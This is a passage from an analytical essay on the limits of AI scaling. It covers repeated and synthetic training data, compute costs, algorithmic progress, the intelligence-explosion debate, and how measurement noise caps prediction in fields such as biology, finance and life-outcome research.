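U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first reading. R\*, estimated from the experiments at about 15, sets how fast repeated text loses its value. When R is small, D′ is almost exactly U(1 + R), so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. As R grows, D′ approaches U(1 + R\*), or about 16 times the original text.

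For a dataset of 100 billion tokens, the formula gives:

| Times read | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last reading, compared with fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion | 85% |
| 16 | 1,600 billion | 1,048 billion | 38% |
| 40 | 4,000 billion | 1,489 billion | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,600 billion | 0% |

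A direct comparison supports the second row. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained for four passes over the same 44 billion tokens, finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

The fourth row is probably too optimistic. In some runs with 44 readings, the loss started to rise partway through training, because the models were memorising the text instead of learning from it. The formula cannot describe this failure.

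Scarce text also changes the best size for a model. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of adding parameters shrinks faster than the benefit of repeating the text, so a developer short of text should put more of any new computation into repetition than into size. In a test with 25 billion tokens and a fixed training budget, they reached a lower loss with a model that had 27% fewer parameters than Hoffmann's recipe recommends and could therefore be trained on the text more times.

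Other researchers have since shown that some of the failure came from the training settings. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how low the loss can go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used only 200 million tokens, and with ordinary settings, training for more passes over the text and adding parameters eventually made the models worse. The loss kept falling as models grew when the researchers used the best strength of weight decay, which was about 30 times the usual one. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which discourages memorising.

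Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit further. Kim and colleagues estimated that all the techniques combined could match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. A single model an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so a user would not have to run all the models.

A 5.17-fold saving is a one-time gain equal to about 19 months of dataset growth at the rate in the AI Index. The experiments were also tiny compared with training a frontier model, and Kim and colleagues had to extrapolate to argue that the saving would persist with more text. But the experiments show that the amount of text does not by itself determine the lowest achievable loss, and that developers who were never short of text had little reason to find out how much more their models could learn from it.

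### Text that models write, and text worth keeping

Developers can also have models write new training data. If a model only produces more text like its training data, that text adds no new information about the world, and errors can build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each model learns only from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear and quality declines. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this depends on discarding the original data. When they kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, the models' loss no longer rose from one generation to the next.

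Synthetic data can add information if something outside the model checks it. A model might write a million programs, run them all and keep those that pass their tests. It then has a million test results that were not in its original training text. Reinforcement learning already works this way, and according to Genewein and colleagues, the training stages after general pretraining have started to match and overtake it in the amount of computation they use. They suggest that simulations and interactive environments might supply much of the data that the web no longer can, but they are unsure how far or how fast developers can take this. Like reinforcement learning, this approach works best where answers are easy to check.

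Developers can also get more from data by selecting it more carefully. Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued in 2022 that a power law partly reflects redundancy, since most new examples repeat what a model has already learned. If developers could perfectly rank examples by how much a model would learn from them, error could in theory fall exponentially with dataset size. In the paper's image classification experiments, error fell faster than the usual power law, though much more slowly than the theory allows.

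Filtering helps least when text is scarce, because it discards some of the supply. Muennighoff and colleagues found that it mainly helped on noisy datasets and did little for clean ones. Filling part of a training set with Python code worked better. This had about the same effect as doubling the amount of text, even on tests that involved no programming.

### Rare concepts

A dataset with many tokens can still have too few examples of particular concepts, and that shortage can be harder to fix than a shortage of tokens. In the 2024 paper *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often more than 4,000 concepts, such as a species of bird or a type of aircraft, appeared in five training datasets. They compared the counts with how well 34 image-and-text models handled those concepts. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so each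 equal gain on a concept required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor.

Suppose a model's accuracy on a concept rises by 10 percentage points each time the number of examples grows tenfold. Going from 30% to 60% then takes 1,000 times as many examples. If the concept appears in one in a million images on the web, and the developer gets more examples only by collecting more of the web, the whole dataset also has to grow 1,000-fold.

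Marcus based his remark that there will never be enough data on this study, and it is good evidence for his point about outliers. The relationship held even when Udandarao and colleagues accounted for how closely the training images resembled the test images. But a developer who knows which concept a model handles poorly can collect examples of just that concept, at a tiny fraction of the cost of enlarging the whole dataset. This helps much less with situations that nobody has thought to list. The models in the study also learned from short captions, so the slope may be different for a language model that can read a description of a bird and reason from it.

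### Chips, electricity and money

Investment is the input whose growth most obviously has to slow. If spending multiplied by 2.5 each year, a developer that spends $1 billion on hardware now would spend about $98 billion in five years and $1.5 trillion in eight. No company and few governments could sustain the last figure.

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether physical limits would be the first to slow scaling. It projected that by 2030 a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. Electricity and the supply of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. Such a run would require hundreds of billions of dollars in hardware, and whether anyone would pay for it was a separate question.

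Electricity is also a political constraint. The AI Index found that the power needed for training doubles about every year. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. Developers can build elsewhere, but such delays reduce the growth rate on which steady progress depends.

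Neil Thompson of MIT and three colleagues made the best-known cost argument in 2021, in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. In statistical theory, cutting a model's error by a factor of k takes at least k² times as much data. If the model also needs k² times as many parameters to fit that data, the computation grows by a factor of k⁴. Thompson and colleagues found growth closer to k⁹ in published results on image classification. Halving the error would then take 2⁹, or 512, times the computation. They calculated that reaching an error of 5% on the standard test would cost $100 billion, and concluded that continuing this way would become unaffordable.

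The argument is right about the steepness, but its conclusion depends on how prices change. At the rates of improvement Genewein and colleagues give for hardware and algorithms, the same budget buys 4.5 times as much effective computation each year as the year before, so a 512-fold increase costs no extra money after about four years. With hardware improvements alone, that would take about fifteen years.

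Falling prices would also let more people use existing AI abilities, and do more with them, even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that without any growth in investment, the computing cost of a given AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They suggest that almost anyone might eventually be able to afford a run like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

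### Whether smaller developers catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Thompson argued in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that, because returns to computation diminish, a company scaling exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage.

We can use the exponent of 0.154 to estimate roughly how long "eventually" might be. Suppose two developers both start with Chinchilla's reducible loss of 0.247. The leader's computation grows fourfold a year. The follower has a fixed budget, so its computation grows only as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of 1.5 a year.

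| Years from now | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 0.247 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.181 | 0.096 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.132 | 0.103 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.071 | 0.067 | 20 |

The difference in loss between the two developers grows for about eight years before it starts to shrink. If their algorithms also improve threefold a year, it starts to shrink after a little over three years. The prediction that their losses will converge is therefore sound, but the follower falls further behind first.

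Convergence in skill is less certain, because it depends on whether users care about the difference in loss or the ratio. On a single multiple-choice question, two models with nearly equal losses will usually do about equally well. But when a task has many steps, the number a model can complete is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate. If errors fell in proportion to the reducible loss, the leader could handle tasks 4.5 times as long after ten years and 20 times as long after twenty. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that differences in loss capture what matters about capability, but that seems wrong for long tasks.

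### Better algorithms as extra computation

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much more computation an older method would need to match a newer one. If the newer method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, its multiplier is 3. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms have improved by a factor of 3 a year for image recognition since 2012, by a similar or larger factor for language, and by a factor of about 6 a year for recent models across many benchmarks. At a factor of 6 a year, algorithms would contribute more than hardware and investment combined.

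Treating algorithmic progress as a separate source of growth assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one. Gundlach and a different group of colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from late 2025. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group removed the main inventions of that period from small models, one at a time, and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other inventions, whose effects the group estimated from published results, added less than another tenfold, which left over 99% of the estimated improvement unaccounted for.

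They found most of it when they compared methods at different scales. The Transformer had a steeper scaling curve than the LSTM, the type of network that language researchers mostly used before, so its advantage grew with computation. When they included this effect, they could explain a gain of 6,930 times, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

In a made-up example, two methods are equally good at one unit of computation, but as computation C grows, the old one's reducible loss falls as C^−0.12 and the new one's as C^−0.154. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^(0.154/0.12), or C^1.28, units, which is C^0.28 times as much computation. This multiplier is under 4 at 100 units and about 50 at a million, even though neither method has changed.

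The Transformer therefore seems to be an exception to the rule, supported by Hestness and colleagues and by Ord, that better methods do not make the curve steeper. If part of the measured gain from algorithms comes from running them at ever larger scale, that part will slow when growth in computation slows. The second row of the table of growth rates is then too optimistic, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year after investment stops growing.

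The evidence conflicts on where future gains will come from. Genewein and colleagues attribute past progress largely to many small changes that add up, which would make further progress fairly dependable. In Gundlach's experiments, however, most of it came from a single invention, and no one can plan when the next will come. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho instead credits the pace of machine learning to researchers sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public challenges with an agreed score. He argues that if deep learning had never taken off, another method given the same money and attention would probably have produced many striking improvements too.

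Donoho's main evidence is that recognition of faces, fingerprints and speech improved through such challenges for decades before deep learning. This makes it more plausible that researchers could find a replacement if the present method stalled, but it does not show that the replacement would have better returns. The leading companies publish much less about their methods than they once did, and if Donoho is right about what caused this progress, that secrecy should slow algorithmic progress across the field.

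### The sceptics of 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Smith (2026) lists the conclusions of its November 2026 report in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that it is now "running into data and compute constraints" and that the frontier is moving toward reasoning and inference. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way." According to Constantin, it considers computation for frontier models too expensive and expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

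These claims are about inputs, so the panel could be right about all of them even if every scaling law continued to hold. The best support for its forecast is that Anthropic improved on the frontier in 2026 with models that used fairly modest amounts of training computation. The best evidence against it is the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss that year, which is hard to reconcile with an already severe shortage of data or chips. OpenAI published those losses in the same month as the report, so the panel probably could not take them into account. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, so it is not predicting a plateau.

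If money and data grow more slowly, AI might make up the difference by doing the research that improves algorithms. The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that it can do so for long. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that new ideas get harder to find, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown.

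A simple model shows how much a loop of that strength would add. Suppose each improvement in algorithms lets AI systems contribute another that is r times as large, which leads to a third that is r² times as large as the first, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r) times the original improvement if r is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise. A loop that would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself has an r between 0.1 and 0.2, so it would add between 11% and 25% to the original improvement.

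At the top of that range, help from AI would speed up algorithmic improvement from threefold a year to about fourfold. If investment stopped growing, developers would then remove 24% of the reducible loss each year, compared with 21% without that help. If investment kept growing, they would remove 31% even without help from AI. On Naam's estimate, AI would therefore make up for about a third of the slowdown caused by a halt in investment growth.

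Running more copies of the same model might strengthen the loop, but Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* that additional agents mostly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once, while their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a large group of agents can solve at least one extremely hard problem. Measuring the returns would require knowing how a much smaller group would have done on it, and nobody has published that. AI research may also be harder to divide up than a proof, since many ideas can be tested only with large training runs, which need chips.

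Naam's critics mostly dispute his numbers, which are bound to change as AI improves. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants the sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are therefore less productive at real jobs. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, called it cogent but dependent on many assumptions. In November, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) wrote that he had grown sceptical of the whole debate as a guide to AI safety. He had already argued that AI would soon be strongly superhuman in most respects without an intelligence explosion.

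Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. In September, he argued partly from the lack of any sign that progress was accelerating. OpenAI's losses, which became public later, did show acceleration. But the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the same rate through 2026, and the bend in OpenAI's curve may only reflect its recovery from two years of failed scaling. Genewein and colleagues consider the strength of the loop unknown, so growth could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between. A better test would be whether the loss kept falling at the old rate after a developer's computation stopped growing but its AI researchers kept working. If it did, the loop would be much stronger than Naam estimates.

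## Why noisy data sets a limit that scale cannot remove

Even a developer with unlimited data, chips and money could not predict everything, because the inputs in a dataset often do not fully determine the outcome. This is why a language model's loss on text has a floor. Data in biology and finance is often much noisier, so models in those fields can stop improving early even if deep learning works as well as ever.

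### Three parts of an error

Suppose a model predicts a number, such as the temperature at which an enzyme works best. Statisticians usually square each error, so that large errors count for more, and take the average. On new cases, this average has three parts:

average squared error = floor + error from too few examples + error from too small a model

The floor is the error that would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the average outcome depends on the inputs. Having too few examples adds error because any limited sample contains coincidences that the model fits as if they were general patterns. A model that is too small makes errors however many examples it gets, just as a straight line cannot follow a curve. Scale reduces only these last two kinds of error, as in Hoffmann's formula for language models, which has the same three terms.

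### Where noise comes from

*Poor measurement* means that recorded values differ from the true ones. If the errors in the outcome are random, they average out over many examples, and a model can still learn the true relationship. Its score still stays low, because testers compare its predictions with outcomes that contain new errors. Errors in the inputs do more damage. If today's thermometer reading is wrong, a weather model starts from the wrong temperature, however many past days it has learned from.

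*Missing variables* affect the outcome but are not in the data. Two enzymes with the same recorded properties may work best at different temperatures because their shapes differ in a way that nobody recorded. *Real chance* is variation that no measurement could predict, such as when a radioactive atom decays.

| Source of noise | Do more examples raise the highest possible score? | What does? |
|---|---|---|
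| Errors in the measured outcome | No, but they help the model learn the true relationship | Better or repeated measurements |
| Errors in the measured inputs | No | Better or repeated measurements |
| Missing variables | No | Measuring those variables |
| Real chance | No | Nothing |

In some systems, small measurement errors make outcomes look random. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes how tiny errors grow over time in chaotic systems, so short-term forecasts work but long-term ones fail. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about a week.

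Poor measurement can make predictions worse even where chance already limits them. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) simulates products spreading from person to person. Some outcomes remained unpredictable even with perfect knowledge of each product's quality. When the typical error in estimating that quality rose from 20% to 30%, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6.

### The noise ceiling

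R² is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1. The noise ceiling is the highest R² that any model could reach:

highest R² = predictable variance / total variance

Suppose the recorded outcome has a variance of 100 and a reliability of 0.6, so 60 of the variance comes from true differences between cases and 40 from measurement error. Suppose also that the true R² is 0.5, meaning the best possible model would predict half of the variance from true differences. Then only 30 of the 100 is predictable, and no model can exceed an R² of 0.30.

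| Change to the data | Reliability | True R² | Highest possible R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A thousand times as many cases | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Four measurements of each outcome, averaged | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| New variables that raise the true R² to 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Both the extra measurements and the new variables | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

Averaging four measurements cuts the error variance from 40 to 10. The total variance falls to 70, and reliability rises to 60/70.

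Li, Zrimec and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise*, used the ceiling on R² to find out what was limiting a real model. If measurement error is the only noise, this ceiling is 1 minus the ratio of the error variance to the total variance. They collected the temperatures at which 5,343 enzymes work best. They estimated a typical error of 7.84°C from enzymes that several experiments had measured, and the standard deviation across the whole dataset was 16.32°C. The ceiling was therefore 1 − (7.84/16.32)², or 0.77.

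Their best model reached an R² of only 0.42, so measurement error was not the main obstacle. Adding the temperature at which each enzyme's organism grows best raised R² to 0.56, although they knew this temperature for only 2,917 of the enzymes. Removing doubtful measurements helped only the models that included growth temperature, and a deep neural network did no better than simpler methods.

### How noise slows learning

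Noise also makes each example less informative, so a model needs more of them to get close to the ceiling. In linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of the inputs, the error above the floor is about

excess error ≈ σ²p/n

where σ² is the variance of the noise, p is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives this as a standard result for cases with the same inputs as the training examples, and it is a good approximation for new cases when n is much larger than p. The model must estimate p weights, and noise adds some error to each. Ten times the noise variance therefore requires ten times the examples.

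In the example with an R² ceiling of 0.30, the error floor is 70. With 100 inputs and 1,000 cases, the excess error is 70 × 100/1,000, or 7, so the model's R² is about 0.23. With 10,000 cases, R² is about 0.29.

The formula also shows why measuring more variables can increase the total error. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) explains that adding variables can lower the floor but makes the relationship harder to learn. Suppose 100 extra variables would lower the floor from 70 to 60. The total error would change from 70 + 7,000/n to 60 + 12,000/n, which is lower only with more than 500 cases.

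Wrong labels have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) explains that if a fraction η of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, D examples are worth about D(1 − 2η)² correct ones. The data is worth 64% as much with 10% of the labels wrong and 4% as much with 40% wrong, so in the second case a developer needs 25 times as many examples.

Subramanyam and colleagues also tested noise in text by replacing half the tokens in some samples with random ones. They changed the data term in Hoffmann's formula to B/(D^β·Q^γ), where Q is the share of samples left intact. The value of noisy data then depends on γ/β. For web text, β and γ were both about 0.40, so the ratio was about 1, as the simplest theory predicts, and a dataset with half its samples corrupted was worth about as much as a clean one half its size. The fitted floor did not change, which suggests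 that more text could make up for the noise. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low value of γ that models tolerate noise better than theory predicts. The ratio supports this for their translation models, where it was about 0.7, but not for web text.

Even clean text is harder to learn where many continuations are reasonable. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) analysed a simplified model in which k next tokens are equally likely. Late in training, the gap between the model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is roughly proportional to k divided by training time. With ten possible next tokens, the model needs about ten times as long to get equally close to that minimum as it does with one. They found the same tendency in a real model with 1 billion parameters, using a 13-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for the true probabilities.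 In their analysis, scale reduces the problem but does not completely remove it.

Noise can also change the slope of a learning curve. In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021) studied a method that predicts new cases from similar past ones. As the number of examples grows, the error first follows the power law for noiseless data, then the shallower one for noisy data. This change could look like the start of a plateau, but with suitable settings the error keeps falling.

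### More cells or better measurements

Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA molecules that a cell's active genes produce. Many versions of the technique detect well under half of these molecules. In *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning*, Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues (2025) studied how this loss affects models by discarding more of the counts. Each model learned to summarise cells, and the researchers measured how many bits of information its summaries contained about a fact the model had not seen, such as the age of the embryo a cell came from.

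They fitted 1,670 models to data on gene activity, images and protein sequences. One formula described the results closely, with an average R² of 0.98:

I = I_max − ½ log₂[(s + 1) / (s + 2^(−2·I_max))]

I is the information captured, and I_max is what the model would capture from perfect measurements of the same number of cells. The quality of the measurements, s, is the ratio of signal to noise, divided by a constant that reflects how sensitive the model is to noise. For gene activity, s is proportional to the number of molecules counted per cell. If I_max is 2 bits, the formula gives:

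| Measurement quality, s | Information captured, in bits | Gain from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | |
| 1 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.06 |

Better measurement can still help when more cells no longer do, though it also has diminishing returns. Most models came within one bit of their limit with fewer than 10,000 cells, while the datasets had roughly 100,000 to 10 million. For scVI, the model with the highest limits, counting more molecules per cell would still improve three of the four tasks, including predicting the proteins on a cell's surface, but existing counts were almost sufficient for predicting embryo age. Noise mattered much less for protein sequences, where errors in up to about one in 1,000 amino acids made little difference.

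One bit is a large margin when the total is only a few bits, so more cells may help more than this suggests. Gowri and colleagues also varied noise and the number of cells separately and did not study model size. Finding the best way to divide a budget between reducing noise and adding cells would require a law that covers both.

### Patterns that a short record cannot teach

A model can also predict badly because the record is too short to reveal a real pattern. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to measure this in financial data. They start with models whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, as in linear regression. The predictions inherit noise from those outcomes, and the variance of the inherited noise is the outcomes' noise variance, σ², times the sum of the squared weights. The *limits-to-learning gap*, L, is the average of that sum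 over the test predictions, and researchers can calculate it from the inputs alone.

If the outcome were pure noise, the model's R² on new data would be about −L, because its predictions would only add noise of their own. Doing better than −L is therefore evidence of a real pattern:

true R² ≥ (measured R² + L) / (1 + L)

If L is 0.5 and the measured R² is −0.2, the true R² is at least 0.3/1.5, or 0.20, even though the model predicts the measured data worse than simply guessing the average would.

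Chen and colleagues trained models on monthly US data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. They first removed the part of each series that its own previous value could predict. The table gives two lower bounds for each series, one for each way of transforming the inputs. Both allow for sampling error.

| Series | Lower bounds on the true R² | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|
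| Stock market returns | 9% and 19% | 2% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% and 0% | 10% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 67% and 41% | 42% |
| Inflation | 0% and 0% | 0% |

If the bounds are right, stock returns contain a pattern that models cannot learn from 684 months of data, and doubling that record would take another 57 years.

The Sharpe ratio compares an investment's extra return with its risk. In the paper's equations, the average squared monthly Sharpe ratio equals R²/(1 − R²). An R² of 2% corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5, and an R² of 9% to 19% corresponds to 1.1 to 1.7. An investor who knew the pattern could therefore have earned two to three times as much for the same risk as one using the best existing model. That is a surprisingly large gain, but it does not refute the bound, because nobody can learn the pattern needed to earn it.

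A more serious concern is that the method assumes the noise has the same variance throughout. Suppose L is 5 and returns are pure noise, but with 20% less variance in the training period than in the test period. The measured R² would be −4 instead of −5, and the formula would put the true R² at 17% or more when it is zero. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues rescaled each series by its recent volatility. The method then worked on simulated data with changing volatility, but real markets may change in other ways. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) also cites critics who attribute some apparent gains from very complex models of returns to statistical artefacts. The 19% is therefore weak evidence of a hidden pattern in returns, but the method shows that a low R² alone cannot prove that an outcome is unpredictable.

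### Whether clear feedback makes scaling more predictable

*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the feedback a task provides is a better predictor of how it will scale than any property of the model.

| Feedback | Example | Expected result of scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop | No improvement |
| Adversarial, because the target reacts to the learner | Ranking websites whose owners game the ranking | Unstable |
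| Noisy | Detecting spam | Depends on the amount of data |
| Indirect, exposing wrong answers but never confirming right ones | Testing programs | Improvement without confirmation |
| Direct | Checking a formal proof | Predictable improvement |

In this account, computer code scales well because compilers and tests identify errors quickly and precisely. Noise "raises the price of learning but does not destroy learnability". For example, it takes about 6,800 flips to tell with 95% confidence whether a coin lands heads 49% or 51% of the time. If the chances were 49.9% and 50.1%, it would take 100 times as many.

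Zhao's formula for the noisy level leaves out the noise, because it assumes that a perfect rule exists and every label is correct. It makes the number of examples needed proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d measures the flexibility of the rules the learner considers, ε is the error it may make, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the formula for flipped labels would multiply that number by about 25.

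Zhao predicts that tasks with clearer feedback will scale more predictably, and accepts that systematic exceptions would count against the theory. Text prediction seems to be an exception. Its feedback is noisy because several next words are often reasonable, yet its loss follows some of the most regular scaling laws known. Image classification, which Zhao also lists as noisy, followed a smooth power law in experiments by Hestness and colleagues. Tasks with noisy feedback can therefore still scale predictably when examples are plentiful.

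The argument is more convincing when limited to tasks without definite right answers. When every answer is definitely right or wrong, noise sets no minimum error rate, so errors can in principle keep falling toward zero. Zhao ranks formal proof among the most learnable tasks, but also writes that language models cannot prove theorems because they only approximate statistical patterns. The mathematical proofs of 2026 support Zhao's ranking but contradict the claim about theorems.

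### How to tell a floor from a lack of data

A *learning curve* shows how error changes as a model trains on larger portions of a dataset. In the example with a floor of 70, the error is 77 with 1,000 cases, 73.5 with 2,000 and 71.75 with 4,000. Each doubling lowers the error half as much as the previous one, so all further doublings together would remove another 1.75, which puts the floor at 70. Real curves are rarely this regular, so Lourie and colleagues' warning against estimating a floor too early also applies here.

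A flat curve may also reflect the limits of the model. Geneformer, a Transformer that Gowri and colleagues tested, tolerated noise well but levelled off 0.4 to 1.4 bits below scVI on the same data. Anyone who had tested only Geneformer could have wrongly attributed the plateau to the data.

*Repeated measurement* shows how much of the noise comes from measuring the outcome. If the errors are independent, the difference between two measurements of the same case has twice the variance of a single measurement's error. In the example, that difference has a variance of 80, so the error variance is 40 and the ceiling is at most 0.60. The real ceiling is only 0.30, because repeated measurements do not detect missing variables or chance. They also miss errors that recur every time, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument.

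A second measurement has errors of its own, so it would predict the first less accurately than a perfect model would. Its R² would be only 0.20, compared with 0.60 for the true value. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) compared four common methods of estimating the ceiling in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* and found that existing methods underestimate it in different settings. A model that seems to have reached the ceiling may therefore still have room to improve.

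*Duplicate cases* have identical inputs but may have different outcomes. No model that uses only those inputs can predict the differences, so researchers can estimate the whole floor from duplicates. In the example, the difference between two duplicates has a variance of 140. The floor is half of that, 70, which gives a ceiling of 0.30. Measurement error accounts for 40 of the 70, so missing variables and chance must account for the other 30. Exact duplicates are rare when there are many inputs. Researchers can use near-duplicates instead, but they may count predictable differences as noise and overestimate the floor.

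| Finding | Likely limit | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Error still falls as cases are added | Too few examples | More cases |
| Error is flat, but a larger or different model does better | The model | A better model |
| Error is flat for every model, and repeated measurements disagree | Measurement | Better or repeated measurements |
| Error is flat for every model, and repeated measurements agree, but duplicates differ | Missing variables or chance | New variables |

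None of these checks can distinguish chance from the effect of a variable that nobody has thought to measure. If a new variable improves predictions, at least some of the apparent chance was missing information, but failing to find such a variable does not prove that the remaining error is chance.

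## Scaling on data about human behaviour, and what a plateau would change there

Records of human behaviour usually involve poor measurement, missing variables and chance, each of which can limit how well the behaviour can be predicted. In some fields, using thousands of times as many cases has barely improved predictions, while in others error keeps falling as the data grows. How much a plateau in general AI models would matter to a field depends on which of these limits the field has reached.

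### Life outcomes

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used survey data to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The survey follows children born in large US cities around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, mostly covering the years from birth to age nine. They were given the age-15 outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half.

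The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than from guessing the average every time. A regression with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries. The variables were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Even the two most different entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth, so the choice of method made little difference.

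Those six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore covered 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models trained to predict each one. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. For the median outcome, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable.

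Composite scales, which combine several answers into one score, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the other outcomes. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this because averaging reduces noise. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as the child's height at 15, with an R² of 0.62. But a regression on two variables, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, predicted measured height equally well.

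These results come from only half the sample, 2,121 families, because the researchers are holding back the other half for a final check. With so few cases, complex models may do badly just because they have too little data to learn from.

In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) tested how much predictions improve with more cases. They organised a challenge in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers first used a detailed survey, and a smaller group then used government registers covering the whole population. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two percentages in the table.

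| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | 987 | About 4 million |
| Share of new parents that the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling for F1 | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Part of the survey's advantage arose because more people in its sample had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. Correcting for this lowered its score to 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.69, so the survey may not have been better by much. But it did at least as well as the registers with about a four-thousandth of the cases. Unlike the registers, the survey data include whether people intended to have children, and a model that used only their answers about this scored 0.64 before the correction.

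When Sivak and colleagues cut the register data to the size of the survey, F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Training on about 4,000 times as many people therefore raised F1 by 0.09, and the gains became marginal after the first 100,000 people. Two more advanced models, a Transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned language model, both scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method that combines many small decision trees.

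The ceilings come from a simulation of conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception, in which the model is given everything else that matters. They vary because nobody knows how many unplanned births result from chance failures of contraception. Predictions from the registers are far below their ceiling, but a better algorithm may not be able to close the gap, because the simulated model is given each person's intentions, while a model trained on registers has to infer them from records of work, income and family.

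### What the surveys missed

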